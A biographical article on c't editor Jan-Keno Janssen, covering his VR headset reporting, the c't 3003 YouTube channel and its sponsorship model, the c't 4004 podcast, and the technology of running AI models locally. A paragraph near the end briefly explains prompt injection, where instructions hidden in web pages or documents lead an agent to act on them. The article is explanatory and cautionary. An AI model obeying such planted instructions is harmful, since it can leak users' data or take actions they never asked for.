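# Jan-Keno Janssen: c't editor, virtual reality reporter and host of c't 3003

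## Reporting on virtual reality and consumer hardware for c't

Jan-Keno Janssen is a technology journalist and an editor at c't, a computer magazine from Hanover. In the 2010s Janssen's beat included smart glasses and virtual reality (VR) headsets, and Janssen later covered artificial intelligence as well. c't (2023) called Janssen a veteran of its YouTube channel, c't 3003.

c't first came out in late 1983. It had started as the computer pages of elrad, an electronics magazine from the same publisher, and it has appeared every two weeks since 1997. Detlef Grell, one of the first editors, recalled in the thirtieth-anniversary issue of c’t (2013) that the team began with four people in an office for two, and that they hurried to build their own computers because the publisher would not buy one for everybody. That publisher is heise, which Heinz Heise founded in 1949 and whose first product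 was an address book for the town of Bünde. The Heise family still owns it. Besides magazines it runs directories, price-comparison sites and a news site, heise online, which by Heise Medien's count has been going for thirty years as of 2026. The news site draws on c't and several sister titles, according to heise online itself, so a piece there may come from a c't editor or from somebody else entirely.

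Much of a c't editor's job is to test devices and tell readers whether they are worth buying. In the anniversary issue, one editor found that a small Asus desktop computer drew 16.3 watts and made 0.9 sone of noise when idle, and concluded that it was too loud and used too much power. Another measured a €150 wireless music link and thought its sound would satisfy most people but not hi-fi enthusiasts. Before writing a guide to building a PC, the editors asked heise online readers what they wanted and got around 500 replies. Readers could also phone in with technical questions for an hour every working day. Jan Schüßler, who had joined as a trainee that March, said he was given responsibility for a page within an hour of arriving, though a colleague then checked the manuscript.

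Every article in the magazine ends with the initials of the editor responsible for it, and the masthead lists the matching names. The masthead of 4 November 2013 includes Jan-Keno Janssen, "jkj", among the editors. The same issue gives starting dates for Grell, Schüßler and a third colleague but not for Janssen, so it shows only that Janssen was on the staff by late 2013.

Two short news items about glasses in that issue carry the initials jkj. Janssen probably wrote both, since neither names another writer, but the initials alone don't prove it, because a guest's memoir in the same issue ends with an editor's initials. The first item is about Samsung's application to the Korean patent office for electronic "sports glasses" with earphones and a small display in front of the left eye. The drawings showed cables, apparently running behind the head to a USB plug. Google's Glass, by contrast,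 was wireless, but its battery lasted less than an hour in continuous use. Samsung's application covered only the design, and it was still unclear whether the company would ever build the glasses.

The second item is about CastAR, glasses for games that combine computer and tabletop play. Two tiny projectors above the lenses throw a 3D image onto a reflective playing surface, a camera on the glasses tracks the player's viewpoint, and a grid of radio tags identifies the figures on the board. Its developers, Jeri Ellsworth and Rick Johnson, were raising money on Kickstarter, where $285 bought the glasses, a surface and a control wand. Neither item is a test, but they show that Janssen was following face-worn displays in 2013, when most of them were still drawings or prototypes.

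### How a VR headset works

Smart glasses like Google's put a small picture in the corner of the wearer's view, while a VR headset replaces the whole view.

For a virtual reality headset, the computer draws the scene twice, side by side on the screen, which the gadget site Wareable compares to a split-screen game for two players. The two pictures show the scene from slightly different angles, and the brain combines them into a space with depth, as The Eclectic Light Company's *VR* (2015) describes for the second developer version of the Oculus Rift.

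A headset also needs lenses, because a screen a few centimetres from the eye is too close to focus on. According to the repair company iFixit, which took a Rift apart, the lenses have to magnify the screen until its edges are out of sight and bend its light into parallel rays, so that the eye can relax as if it were looking at something far away.

In "Die virtuelle Revolution", published in the c't wissen special issue *Virtual Reality* (2016), Janssen attributed the persuasive power of VR to two factors: a wide field of view and head tracking, which transfers head movements into the virtual world. He considered the wide view the simpler of the two, since it only requires magnifying lenses. Some black border always remains, as with a diving mask or ski goggles, but the view is wide enough to trick the brain.

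Tracking takes more effort. A cheap smartphone holder uses the phone's gyroscope, compass and acceleration sensors, which register only how the head tilts and turns, so the view doesn't respond when the wearer leans forward. Better headsets therefore also track their position in the room. The Rift and Sony's PlayStation VR used cameras for this, and the HTC Vive used invisible laser beams. The Rift's camera detected small infrared lights in the headset. iFixit found these at the back as well as the front, so the camera could still track wearers who turned right round.

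Delay is a serious problem in virtual reality. If someone turns their head at 180 degrees per second and the picture arrives a twentieth of a second late, the virtual world is nine degrees behind the head. The sense of balance registers the turn at once but the eyes do not, and this mismatch can make people ill, much as a boat does.

Low resolution causes a different problem, because the lenses that hide the edges of the screen also enlarge its pixels. The first developer version of the Rift had a screen of 1280 by 800 pixels, or 640 by 800 for each eye, according to Universität Bremen's *Oculus Rift*, a set of student slides. Across a view 90 degrees wide, 640 pixels works out to about seven per degree, while good eyesight can separate around sixty. The slides also list visible red, green and blue dots inside each pixel and smearing in moving images. Screenshots in Microsoft's *Hands on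 with Oculus Rift virtual reality development kit* (2013) show that a driving game that filled a monitor at 1280 by 800 had half that width per eye in the headset.

### The 2013 test of the Oculus Rift

Oculus, the start-up behind the Rift, asked for $250,000 on Kickstarter in August 2012. It raised that amount within four hours and about $2.4 million in total. The first headsets went to developers, but anyone could order one online, and c't tested this version in issue 10 of 2013.

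c't's press release *VR-Brille revolutioniert virtuelle Welten* (2013) is enthusiastic about the Rift. It gives the horizontal field of view as 90 degrees, at least twice what the competition offered. (*Willkommen in der Matrix*, in the games magazine GameStar, gives 110 degrees for an earlier prototype.) The c't editor Hartmut Gieselmann explained that the Sony and Zeiss models showed a distant virtual screen with a lot of black around it, whereas in the Rift one forgot reality within seconds. The press release also describes the padding as comfortable and reports that the sensor followed every turn of the head without noticeable delay. At $300 plus shipping, the Rift was cheap enough that Gieselmann spoke of opening VR to the mass market.

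One complaint was the Rift's low resolution, which c't treated as a minor drawback in a device for developers. The other looks more serious in hindsight. Software for the Rift was at an early stage, and users could feel sick if the settings were not all right. Even the racing driver Michael Schumacher had suffered from this in a driving simulator. Good sensors alone did not solve the problem, because the software of each game also had to be right.

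Janssen may not have done any of this work. The press release quotes only one editor, Gieselmann, and names neither Janssen nor the author of the test. heise also made a video that year on how the Rift works, "So funktioniert die Oculus Rift". The Bremen students list it among their sources without naming a presenter, so there's no good reason to credit Janssen with that either. The 2013 verdict is best read as the magazine's, and Janssen's own came three years later.

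### The 2016 special issue and its forecast

Facebook bought Oculus in March 2014 for $400 million in cash and $1.6 billion in shares, and the first consumer headsets went on sale in 2016. Janssen wrote in the special issue that Oculus had already shipped tens of thousands of Rifts and that PlayStation VR was due in October, so the issue came out in 2016, before that month.

Janssen's editorial opens by complaining that being a VR fan is hard, because people who haven't tried the technology remain unconvinced however much one raves about it. Sceptics would say that it was just a Nintendo Wii with a screen in front of your face. Janssen wanted to let them try it, so the issue came with a folding cardboard viewer with two lenses. It held the reader's smartphone, ideally one with a screen of about five inches. A rubber band kept the phone in place, and a hole on the underside let the reader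 operate it with a thumb. Janssen acknowledged that the viewer did not match a Rift or a Vive, partly because it tracked only the tilt and turn of the head, but wrote that it would give people at least a feeling for the "revolutionary potential" of VR.

Janssen also argued in the editorial that VR is good for more than games, citing two of the issue's reports. One was about Audi's virtual car showroom, and the other was about putting headsets on roller coaster passengers to freshen up an old ride. (The contents page names no author for either report.) I think these were quite shrewd examples, because neither use depends on people having a headset at home. The dealer or the park buys the equipment, and the customer only has to put it on. The issue also included a comparison of the new headsets, an article on simulator sickness and ratings of apps on a nausea scale.

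The bolder claims are in Janssen's article. He wrote that VR for entertainment had been stone dead since the 1990s, and that the systems still used by industry and the military were far too expensive for private buyers. Now Oculus, HTC and Sony were making VR affordable for the masses for the first time. According to the article's introduction, the technology is well on its way to setting off a revolution. A caption places VR just short of the "plateau of productivity" in the hype cycle, the market research firm Gartner's chart of how new technologies go from excitement through disappointment to ordinary use.

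Janssen's evidence for all this was mostly how people react inside a headset. In a demo for the Vive, the floor opens to reveal a deep drop. Janssen wrote that wearers asked to take a step forward stop dead at the edge, although they know perfectly well that they are looking at a display. This is good evidence that the illusion works, but much weaker evidence that people will want it every evening, which must also be true for the mass-market forecast to hold.

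Janssen also expressed plenty of caution in the article. Without hand controllers, which only the Vive had then, Janssen felt like a patient with locked-in syndrome, able to see the world but hardly able to act in it. Janssen warned that complex games would take time and that readers would need patience until there was something to hold their interest after the first "wow". Janssen was also unimpressed by 360-degree films. These are flat videos on the inside of a virtual sphere, so the viewer can look around but can't lean in, and even 4K footage looked coarse through the lenses.

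Some of these worries turned out to matter. The online shop Galaxus quotes the verdict of c't testers who compared the Rift, the Vive and PlayStation VR. They wanted the tracking of one, the controllers of another, and the comfort and price of the third, but no headset offered all of these. About three years after the 2016 launches, Ziesecke wrote in GameStar that their own flaws had spoiled the Rift's and the Vive's chances of greater success. Ziesecke's reasons were that the hardware didn't suit beginners, it needed a powerful computer, the picture put off players with sharp monitors, and there was little software. In 2016, Janssen had warned readers about the shortage of software.

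Bigger companies also struggled with VR. In December 2023 PC Games Hardware reported that Microsoft was dropping its VR features from Windows. According to heise online's *One year of Vision Pro*, Apple's headset had a picture that no competitor could match, but it was too expensive and too cumbersome to put on, so its owner left it in the cupboard more and more. This was nearly the opposite of Janssen's complaint in the 2016 editorial, that it was difficult to get people to try a headset even once.

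In September 2026 Meta, as Facebook now calls itself, announced a headset that weighs about 100 grams. According to heise online's *Neue VR-Brille von Meta* (2026), the company wants to revive the industry with it, and heise online's *Meta VR Glasses ausprobiert* (2026) asks whether it can attract new groups of users. An industry past the plateau of productivity would hardly need reviving, so Janssen's 2016 forecast for the mass market was too optimistic, at least on timing. The two heise online announcements name no author, and neither they nor the Vision Pro article shows whether Janssen would agree.

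Meta's new glasses address one old objection to VR, having to strap a box to the face. Ernicke reported in *Meta VR Glasses*, for the German site ComputerBase, that Meta has moved the processor, battery and storage into a separate puck, which makes the part worn on the head about a fifth as heavy as the company's Quest 3. The glasses go on sale in spring 2027 for $1,299.99, more than four times what Oculus charged for the developer version that c't tested in 2013.

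## The start of the YouTube channel c't 3003 and how it works

c't 3003 is a YouTube channel produced by c't, which Janssen now hosts with colleagues. Its exact starting date is uncertain, but it was running by the summer of 2021, five years after the special issue on virtual reality. Heise surveyed its podcast listeners between July and September of that year. Most of those who answered a question about c't 3003 had already watched it, according to the publisher's brochure for advertisers, *Direkt am Ohr unserer User und leidenschaftlichen Leser* (2021).

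The survey is much better evidence for the start date than a humorous interview that c't published in 2023, which seems to imply that the channel started in 2022. Nobody could have watched it in 2021 if that were true. The interview is set in 2062, when Janssen lives in a "digital loft" in orbit and celebrates forty years of c't 3003 over cake. It is fiction, and forty is a round number. The joke may have come from the magazine's own fortieth anniversary in 2023.

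It's harder to establish who founded the channel. heise's later material for advertisers names presenters but no founder. In the fictional interview, Janssen remembers seeing Johanna, a fourth-generation member of the Heise family, at branding events when c't 3003 was starting. After the interviewer recalls that the magazine's homepage was too rigidly structured for a while, Janssen also feels lucky to have started on YouTube without a content management system, the software behind a publisher's website. If these remarks rest on real memories, Janssen was on the team from the beginning, though not necessarily as its founder, and YouTube appealed partly because the team didn't have to wait for the publisher's technology.

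Janssen also jokes about recruitment in the interview. heise's standard job adverts promised free drinking water, and Janssen remarks that nobody would have moved to another town for that, so Janssen wrote "YouTube mit Tarifgehalt" (YouTube on a union-scale salary) instead. The joke works because many people who make a living on YouTube lack a steady salary. The interview is set in space, so it is hard to tell whether Janssen ever placed such an advert, but it is plausible that the people who make c't 3003 are employees of a publishing house.

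The survey also gives a rough idea of how well known the channel was in 2021. Of the 192 people who answered whether they had watched c't 3003, 157 (82%) had, and 71% of those 157 liked it. These figures are high, but the respondents were heise online users who listen to heise podcasts, so they were more likely than most people to have come across a c't channel. The survey had about 510 participants, most of whom answered the other questions, and the brochure does not explain why only 192 answered this one. If all the others had never watched the channel, the share of viewers would be about 31%.

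One early video, "Deutschlands Digital-Fails" (Germany's digital failures), came out shortly before the German federal election of September 2021. It condensed a series of interviews about the parties' election programmes into about a quarter of an hour. Saarland University's *Nachrichten der Woche* (2021), a digest of news on technology and law, first announced the interviews on 1 September and added a link to the video within about a week. The digest calls them "Neuland" (uncharted territory) interviews, a word Germans have used mockingly about digital policy since Angela Merkel applied it to the internet in 2013. The channel was therefore covering politics as well as gadgets in its first known year. The digest doesn't name the interviewers or the presenter, so it doesn't establish whether Janssen worked on the video.

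### The team and the weekly video

c't 3003 publishes a video every Friday, usually 10 to 20 minutes long. heise's *YouTube*, a web page for advertisers, names four editors as its makers: Janssen, Lukas Rumpler, Sahin Erengil and Pascal Schewe. The team has changed over the years. heise's *c’t 3003* (2024), an earlier rate sheet, names only Janssen and Johannes Börnsen, and so does the German sheet from the following winter, heise's *c’t 3003* (2025). By the middle of that year an English sheet with the same title, heise's *c’t 3003* (2025), refers to the "video makers around Jan-Keno Janssen" and leaves Börnsen out. Janssen is the only person whom all four name.

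The rate sheets also show the channel's growth. The table adds figures from heise's *Impact Media* (2026), a price list from March 2026. The entry in that list has no printed title, but its Friday schedule and account links match c't 3003.

| Rate sheet | Subscribers | Views per video in first four weeks | Price of short sponsored segment | Price of long sponsored segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 149,000 (July) | at least 50,000 | €5,500 | €7,900 |
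| Early 2025 | 170,000 (January) | at least 70,000 | €6,200 | €8,200 |
| Mid-2025 | 191,000 (May) | at least 70,000 | €6,200 | €8,200 |
| March 2026 | 218,000 | 97,000 | €6,500 | €8,500 |
| Web page, undated | 234,000 | about 70,000 | €6,200 | €8,200 |

The web page has the highest subscriber count but still lists the prices and views from 2025. Heise probably updated only the subscriber count, in which case 97,000 is the better estimate of views per video. Subscribers have grown by 57% since July 2024. Some videos get far more views than average, and according to the sheets for 2024 and 2025, the right topic can bring well over 200,000.

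Subscriber counts are a poor guide to how many people watch. Heise's weekly talk show, the heiseshow, has 164,000 subscribers on its channel and gets about 5,000 views per video. The publisher's general channel, heise & c't, has 166,000 subscribers and gets about 70,000 views per video, with videos of three to ten minutes. c't 3003 has a larger following than the general channel and holds its audience far better than the talk show, although heise publishes all three.

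heise promotes the channel as "sometimes silly, but always technically sound", with subjects from the Raspberry Pi, a tiny cheap computer, to phones and electric scooters. The main selling point is that more than 60 c't editors support it with their knowledge. That is a claim from an advertising department, but there are signs of how it works in practice. For heise online's *Wir haben ein 3003-Video mit ArtCraft geschnitten!*, the team edited one of its own videos with ArtCraft, and the description links to a written test by a colleague called André of programs that pass for alternatives to Adobe's. The colleague had compared the software, and the channel then tried it on a real job.

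A video from November 2026 on running AI models at home gives an idea of how the channel builds a test. *s3ntube · Lokale KI* (Spaan, 2026) lists its chapters. The video opens with an introduction and an overview, then spends about two minutes on a "giraffe test" and two more on memory. The longest chapter covers the test machines and their measurements. It lasts over seven minutes, about a third of the running time, much as in a printed c't test. The video then moves on to installation and ends with the differences between Linux, Windows and macOS. This last chapter begins just before the twenty-minute mark, so the team evidently doesn't treat 20 minutes as a strict limit.

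The team also uses TikTok and Instagram, and heise puts videos on its own site, which runs on the open-source software PeerTube. A newsletter, "c't 3003 Hype", goes out every Thursday. It has about 6,000 contacts according to a price list, less than three per cent of the subscriber count listed there for the channel.

Less is known about the viewers. The sheets for 2024 and 2025 describe a target group that is 93% male, with 63% aged 16 to 44. These figures come from AWA, a German market survey, and appear next to a count of 355,000 c't readers who regularly use YouTube and similar sites. They seem to describe those readers rather than the people who watch c't 3003.

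### Sponsored segments in a channel that tests products

A company can buy a segment at the start of a c't 3003 video. The cheaper package lasts up to 30 seconds, and heise recommends it for software, digital services and events. The more expensive one lasts about 60 seconds and also shows the product, at least in the background, so it suits hardware. Both now include a logo in one of the channel's short Instagram videos and a link in its profile. In the 2024 and 2025 sheets, heise promises that each episode will have only one sponsor.

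If heise sold advertising for every Friday at March 2026 prices, it would take in between €338,000 and €442,000 a year before tax, discounts and agency commission. That is a lot for a channel with four named editors, but it is an upper limit because some Fridays may go unsold.

Sponsorship is a problem for c't 3003 because the channel tests the kinds of products its sponsors sell. A laptop maker could pay for a minute at the start of one video, and the team could be testing that company's laptop a month later. Even if no sponsor asks for a kinder verdict, the presenters know who has paid, and viewers who hear mild criticism may wonder whether it would otherwise have been harsher. A fixed salary, if "YouTube mit Tarifgehalt" is an accurate description, would help somewhat, because the presenters would not lose income directly when a sponsor left, although their employer would.

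Sponsors can approve their segment before it goes out, and heise wants their briefing ten working days before the broadcast. As worded in the sheet, this approval covers only the sponsored segment, which is normal for an advert. Letting a sponsor approve the test itself would be much more worrying, but heise doesn't offer that in any of the sheets.

The host of c't 3003 may also present its adverts. heise calls the segments "native", which in its podcast price list (heise, 2026) means that the host writes a script and talks about the product in their own words. If the word means the same on YouTube, the same person could recommend a sponsor's product and test a rival's ten minutes later. This is a guess, because the c't 3003 sheets don't specify who speaks.

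The third package on the 2024 sheet raises a more serious problem. For €13,500, heise offered product placement, a "targeted and exclusive integration" of the sponsor's product for at least four weeks. Viewers can recognise a segment at the start of a video as separate and skip it, but it is harder for them to distinguish a product that appears in the programme for a month from one the editors chose because they liked it. The package is missing from both 2025 sheets and from the 2026 prices. heise may have dropped it on principle or because nobody bought it. Either way, the current offer is easier to reconcile with independent testing.

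For €6,900, a company can have one of its employees appear as the guest on a heise interview podcast, with questions agreed beforehand and a sponsor's notice in the episode description. The c't 3003 packages don't include anything like this.

None of the c't 3003 rate sheets includes a rule to keep sponsors and tests apart, such as a ban on companies sponsoring videos about their own products or a waiting period between a sponsorship and a test. The editors may well have such a rule, since rate sheets are written for advertisers and there would be little reason to print it there. Johanna's birthday wish in the fictional interview, that c't stay as independent as it is, doesn't establish one. To check whether sponsors and tests are kept apart, a viewer would have to compare the sponsors of past videos with the products c't 3003 tested around the same time.

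The audience seems divided about advertising. In the 2021 survey, 40% of podcast listeners found podcast adverts annoying, 45% didn't mind them and 3% liked them. Eleven per cent had bought something because of one. The question was about podcasts, not YouTube, but some of these listeners also watched c't 3003.

### The podcast c't 4004

The channel also has an offshoot, a conversation podcast called c't 4004, which Janssen hosts with Christian Lutz-Weicken. According to the show's own description, reproduced in Rephonic's *c't 4004*, Lutz-Weicken is Janssen's friend, and listeners can expect a review of the week in technology at worst and "magic" at best, along with tech journalists' trade secrets. According to heise's *The Best Buddies podcast*, an advert for sponsors, episodes run 40 to 70 minutes, have regular segments and come out every Thursday. The episodes also appear as videos on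 the c't 3003 channel.

c't 4004 differs from the Friday c't 3003 videos in ways that affect how to judge what Janssen says in it. A c't 3003 test runs for about 20 minutes and is based on measurements and a script, or at least a plan. In c't 4004, two friends talk for up to an hour or more, and heise advertises the show as "opinionated". One segment is the "take of the week", which in one episode was that Kleinanzeigen, a German classified ads site, is dead for anything that has to be sent by post. It would be unfair to hold an opinion like that to the standard of a laboratory test.

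heise advertises the podcast as "barely launched and already a hit" without giving a launch date. Rephonic, a podcast directory, put the start at six months earlier and counted five episodes, the latest of which dealt with CES, the electronics fair held in Las Vegas each January. If that was the fair of 2026, c't 4004 began in the second half of 2025 or at the very start of 2026. Five episodes in six months is also far from weekly. Janssen and Lutz-Weicken may have started slowly, and they called that latest episode the longest so far because so much had piled up.

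Some evidence supports calling c't 4004 a "hit". Apple Podcasts' *Technologie*, an undated snapshot of the German technology chart, has it in third place, one ahead of the heiseshow. heise online lists c't 4004 among the fifteen podcasts in its advertising network. The June 2026 price list includes an unnamed Thursday show that fits c't 4004 well, with episodes of about an hour and 30,000 plays a week across audio and video. Advertisers on that show pay €180 per thousand plays to have their message read by the hosts (Janssen or Lutz-Weicken, if the show is c't 4004), or €125 for a trained speaker.

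## How Janssen came to cover artificial intelligence

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, c't 3003 had been running for more than a year, and Janssen had been writing about headsets and other gadgets since at least 2013. Four years after the release, the channel was testing which AI models people could run on their own computers. It is uncertain when in those years Janssen first covered AI, or why. The best evidence is the order of events, which suggests that the channel took up AI as one more thing to test at home, after other c't editors had started writing about it.

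c't covered language models, programs trained on text to predict what comes next, before ChatGPT made them famous. Jo Bager and Pina Merkert recalled in c't's *ChatGPT & Co* (2023), a special issue, that the magazine had reported at length on GPT-3, a model from 2020. What ChatGPT added was mainly convenience. Earlier models had been complicated to use, and now anyone could type a question into a browser. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced more than a million registered users within five days.

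In the same issue, Mirko Dölle explained how to install Stable Diffusion at home, a free AI program that generates images from written descriptions. Online services such as Midjourney allowed only a few free attempts, but Stable Diffusion needed no subscription and would run on a discarded gaming PC with 8 GB of memory and a 4 GB graphics card. Even a six-year-old graphics card was 80 to 100 times faster than an ordinary processor. Dölle warned that a few words in the request could make the difference between a great illustration for a presentation and a nightmarish dystopia.

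Stable Diffusion, the program Dölle chose for the guide, is now dated. Its creators now work as Black Forest Labs, and according to Willison, a programmer who writes a weblog about AI, they released a small, free version of their newer FLUX.2 in January 2026. The point about the graphics card still holds, and c't applied it in 2023 by comparing how well different cards ran Stable Diffusion. Such a test is closely related to consumer hardware, which Janssen already covered.

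Chatbots were harder to test. To compare seven AI search services, c't translated about 40 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of more than 800 that researchers from Oxford and OpenAI had compiled to measure how often models repeat common falsehoods. The c't editor Hartmut Gieselmann warned that the results were snapshots and hardly reproducible, because a service might answer the same question differently the second time and manufacturers kept changing their models in the background.

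c't measures the power consumption of computers to a tenth of a watt, and anyone who doubts a figure can repeat the measurement. A chatbot test may be impossible to repeat, because last month's version may no longer exist. A local model, which runs on the user's own computer, mostly avoids this problem because its file stays the same until somebody replaces it. Viewers can download the same file and repeat the test. That may help explain why c't 3003 took up local models, although Janssen's own reason could be different.

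### Why c't told most readers to wait in 2023

In November 2023 c't published another special issue on AI, which appeared in English as *Working with AI* (2023). In it, Merkert wrote that free language models could run on a reader's own hardware and come close to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Meta had started this in February by publishing its LLaMA models. It meant them only for researchers, but a day later they were available from several places on the internet. People who ran a model at home did not have to send private text to a cloud service, and they had full control over the instructions, so they could make the chatbot cynical or funny.

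Merkert encouraged readers to play with the models but still thought that 99 per cent of users should wait until the software had matured. The team had wasted days trying to compile the necessary software. One file format had gone through three versions that year, so previously downloaded models might not work with the latest version of the program.

Wilhelm Drehling was more pessimistic in the same issue, writing that it was "almost impossible" to run language models on one's own PC. Drehling instead used Colab, a Google service that lends out computing power for free. The number of bits probably explains why Merkert and Drehling seem to contradict each other.

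### How quantisation fits a large model into a small computer

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, which the developers set by training it. A computer has to hold them in memory to produce text, and the space they need depends on how many bits each one takes up. Quantisation means storing each parameter in fewer bits.

Take a model with 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter it needs

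27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 GB.

At 4 bits, or half a byte, it needs

27 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB.

Graphics cards for games don't have 54 GB of memory, but several have 16 GB.

The drawback is lost precision, because 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 values and 4 bits only 16. Quantisation programs limit this loss by dividing the parameters into small groups and storing a scale for each group. If the scale is 0.1, for example, the parameters 0.12, −0.33 and 0.70 become the whole numbers 1, −3 and 7. When the model runs, the computer multiplies these by 0.1 and gets 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7, which are close to the originals. The scales also take up some space, so a real 4-bit file is a little larger than calculated. The answers usually get only slightly worse at 4 bits but tend to deteriorate quickly with fewer.

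This probably explains the disagreement in the 2023 issue. Drehling used Falcon-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that takes up 14 GB at 16 bits, and wrote that it "just fits" into the free version of Colab, which had 15 GB of graphics memory. Merkert recommended llama.cpp, which can run quantised models. At 4 bits, a model of the same size needs only about 3.5 GB.

Drehling's article also wrongly explains "7B" as seven billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and so as the amount of text used in training. The figure is the number of parameters, as Merkert's article correctly states for LLaMA. Readers need that number to decide how much memory to buy, so the mistake would have confused them. The publisher warned that the English edition was a machine translation and might contain errors, but this mistake is unlikely to come from the translation because it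 runs through several sentences.

The table below compares the calculation with practical advice. The first two recommendations are from Holger Bleich's article in the November 2023 issue, and the other two are from slides for a webinar by Universität zu Köln (2025).

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Recommended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | Graphics card with 6 GB (c't) |
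| 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | Graphics card with 12 GB (c't) |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | Possibly a high-end PC with an Nvidia 5080 (Universität zu Köln) |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Server with a professional card such as the RTX 6000 Ada (Universität zu Köln) |

None of these recommendations would work at 16 bits. The "possibly" for 30 billion parameters also makes sense, because the model alone would fill 15 of the 16 GB of memory on an Nvidia 5080. The remaining 1 GB has to hold the working memory, mainly intermediate results that the computer keeps for every token of the conversation. A long document can therefore use up the memory of a machine that handles short questions easily.

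Size also affects speed. The computer normally has to read all the parameters once for each new token, so the top speed is roughly the memory's transfer rate divided by the size of the model. With memory that delivers 270 GB per second, the 54 GB version of the example could produce at most five tokens per second and the 13.5 GB version twenty. Some models run faster because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but they still need enough memory to hold them all.

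### The local AI test of November 2026

c't 3003 took up these questions in its video on running AI models at home, "Lokale KI: Das läuft auf DEINEM Rechner" (Local AI: what runs on YOUR computer). Spaan posted it on Saturday 7 November 2026, so the channel probably released it the day before, on its usual Friday. Spaan credits the test to c't 3003 and names no presenter. Janssen may well have presented it, but it's safer to attribute the test to the team.

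The video spends just under three minutes on the current state of local AI before the "giraffe test". Spaan lists this chapter without explaining it. The name suggests that the team gave each model the same task involving a giraffe, most likely a picture. That would suit a video well, because viewers can easily spot errors such as a fifth leg. It would be weak evidence of a model's general ability, though, because a model that draws a giraffe well may still write poor German. A model's answers also vary, so one attempt each would prove little.

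The next chapter covers which memory and which quantisation to choose, two choices that depend on each other. A model with seven billion parameters at 16 bits takes up 14 GB, about the same as one with 27 billion at 4 bits. Someone with a 16 GB graphics card could load either, and the larger model is usually the better choice despite its lower precision.

The quality of a model's answers matters as well as whether it fits. For *LM Studio allows testing of local DeepSeek models on Apple Silicon Macs*, heise online briefly tried models of different sizes in LM Studio, a program for running them at home. The downloads ranged from 4 GB to more than 40 GB, and the smaller models tended to invent more. A fast answer is little use if it's wrong, so speed tests also need a quality check. The giraffe test may have served that purpose in the c't 3003 video.

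The measurements in the video's longest chapter depend on the type of computer, because a PC's graphics card has its own memory, while the processor and graphics unit of a recent Mac share theirs. A Mac with plenty of memory can therefore load a model too large for most gaming cards. heise online also mentions that LM Studio offers models in MLX, an Apple format that uses this shared memory better, so the software can affect the result on the same machine.

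Installation takes up less than a minute and a half of the video, whereas Merkert's team lost days to it in 2023. By June 2026, *Lokale KI* (2026), a beginners' guide from HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences, described local AI as free and said setup took a few minutes. After installing a program called Ollama and downloading a model, beginners could work entirely offline. Merkert's advice to wait was sensible in 2023, but it is now out of date, as is the use of GPT-3.5 as the standard for a good answer.

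The change was visible before the November video. In October 2025, Spaan posted a video whose title describes local AI as "jetzt WIRKLICH brauchbar" (now REALLY usable). According to the title, the video shows which hardware can run it. It may also be from c't 3003, since its subject and use of capitals are similar, but Spaan's list of related posts doesn't name the channel.

After installation, the team turned to specialised runtimes such as Strata. A runtime is the program that loads the model and does the calculations. One example is llama.cpp. Another is Ollama, which is popular with beginners because it automates much of the work, including quantisation, according to Universität zu Köln. A specialised runtime can be worth the extra effort if it runs the model faster on a particular machine.

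The chapter on agents lasts about two minutes. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, for instance by opening files, running commands and checking the results. It needs a harness, a program that passes the model's requests to the computer and returns the results. Running an agent demands much more of a home machine than a chat does. Every file the agent reads takes up more working memory, and five tokens per second is tolerable for a short answer but very slow over fifty steps.

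Agents also weaken the argument that local AI is private. HTW Berlin promises that the user's data will not leave the machine, which is true of a model that only answers questions. But an agent with internet access can send data out, wherever the model runs. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them. c't warned readers about this risk in AI search engines in 2023. The risk is greater with an agent, because it can act on the instructions as well as repeat them.

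### Big promises and dependence on large companies

Most of the warnings about AI in the two special issues concern exaggerated promises and unreliable answers. Gieselmann promised in the November 2023 editorial to show where AI's promises were "just hot air", and had written earlier that year that even GPT-4 made up 20 to 30 per cent of its statements. That figure describes a model from early 2023 and can't be applied to current ones. Philipp Schönthaler took a more philosophical view in the c't issue on ChatGPT, writing that nobody had proved or disproved that a model could arrive at the meaning of language through statistics alone.

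These are Gieselmann's and Schönthaler's opinions, and appearing in the same magazine doesn't make them Janssen's. His podcast, c't 4004, is a better source for what he thinks of AI.

In 2023, Bleich was concerned about data protection. Companies that forwarded customers' messages to OpenAI often passed on personal data without being able to tell the customers what would happen to it. According to Bleich, most experts thought this was incompatible with European data protection law, because people can't give informed consent to something so opaque. Bleich wrote that such companies were on "very thin ice" and should urgently consider hosting a model themselves.

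Even then, they would still have depended on large companies. Bleich compared four providers that rented out servers with a suitable graphics card for between €302 and €490 a month, and three of them were Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Buying the card instead cost at least €1,700, and it came from Nvidia. Bleich thought very little was possible in generative AI without Nvidia's products.

A home user doesn't need a rented server but still needs a model, and large companies make many of the free ones. CorrelAid's *Wir haben AGI zuhause*, a slide deck on self-hosting language models, lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the suppliers. OpenAI's gpt-oss has few licence restrictions, but Meta's licence forbids commercial use of Llama 4 in the EU. A business in the EU that chose Llama 4 to become independent of American cloud services would therefore still be restricted by an American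 company's licence.

A model's file also retains its maker's decisions. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, may refuse to discuss the 1989 massacre in Tiananmen Square because of Chinese censorship, even when it runs on a computer in Hanover. But heise online points out that modified versions get round this, and users can choose one instead. They can also keep an old version for as long as their computer can run it, whereas customers of a cloud service lose access when the company withdraws it.
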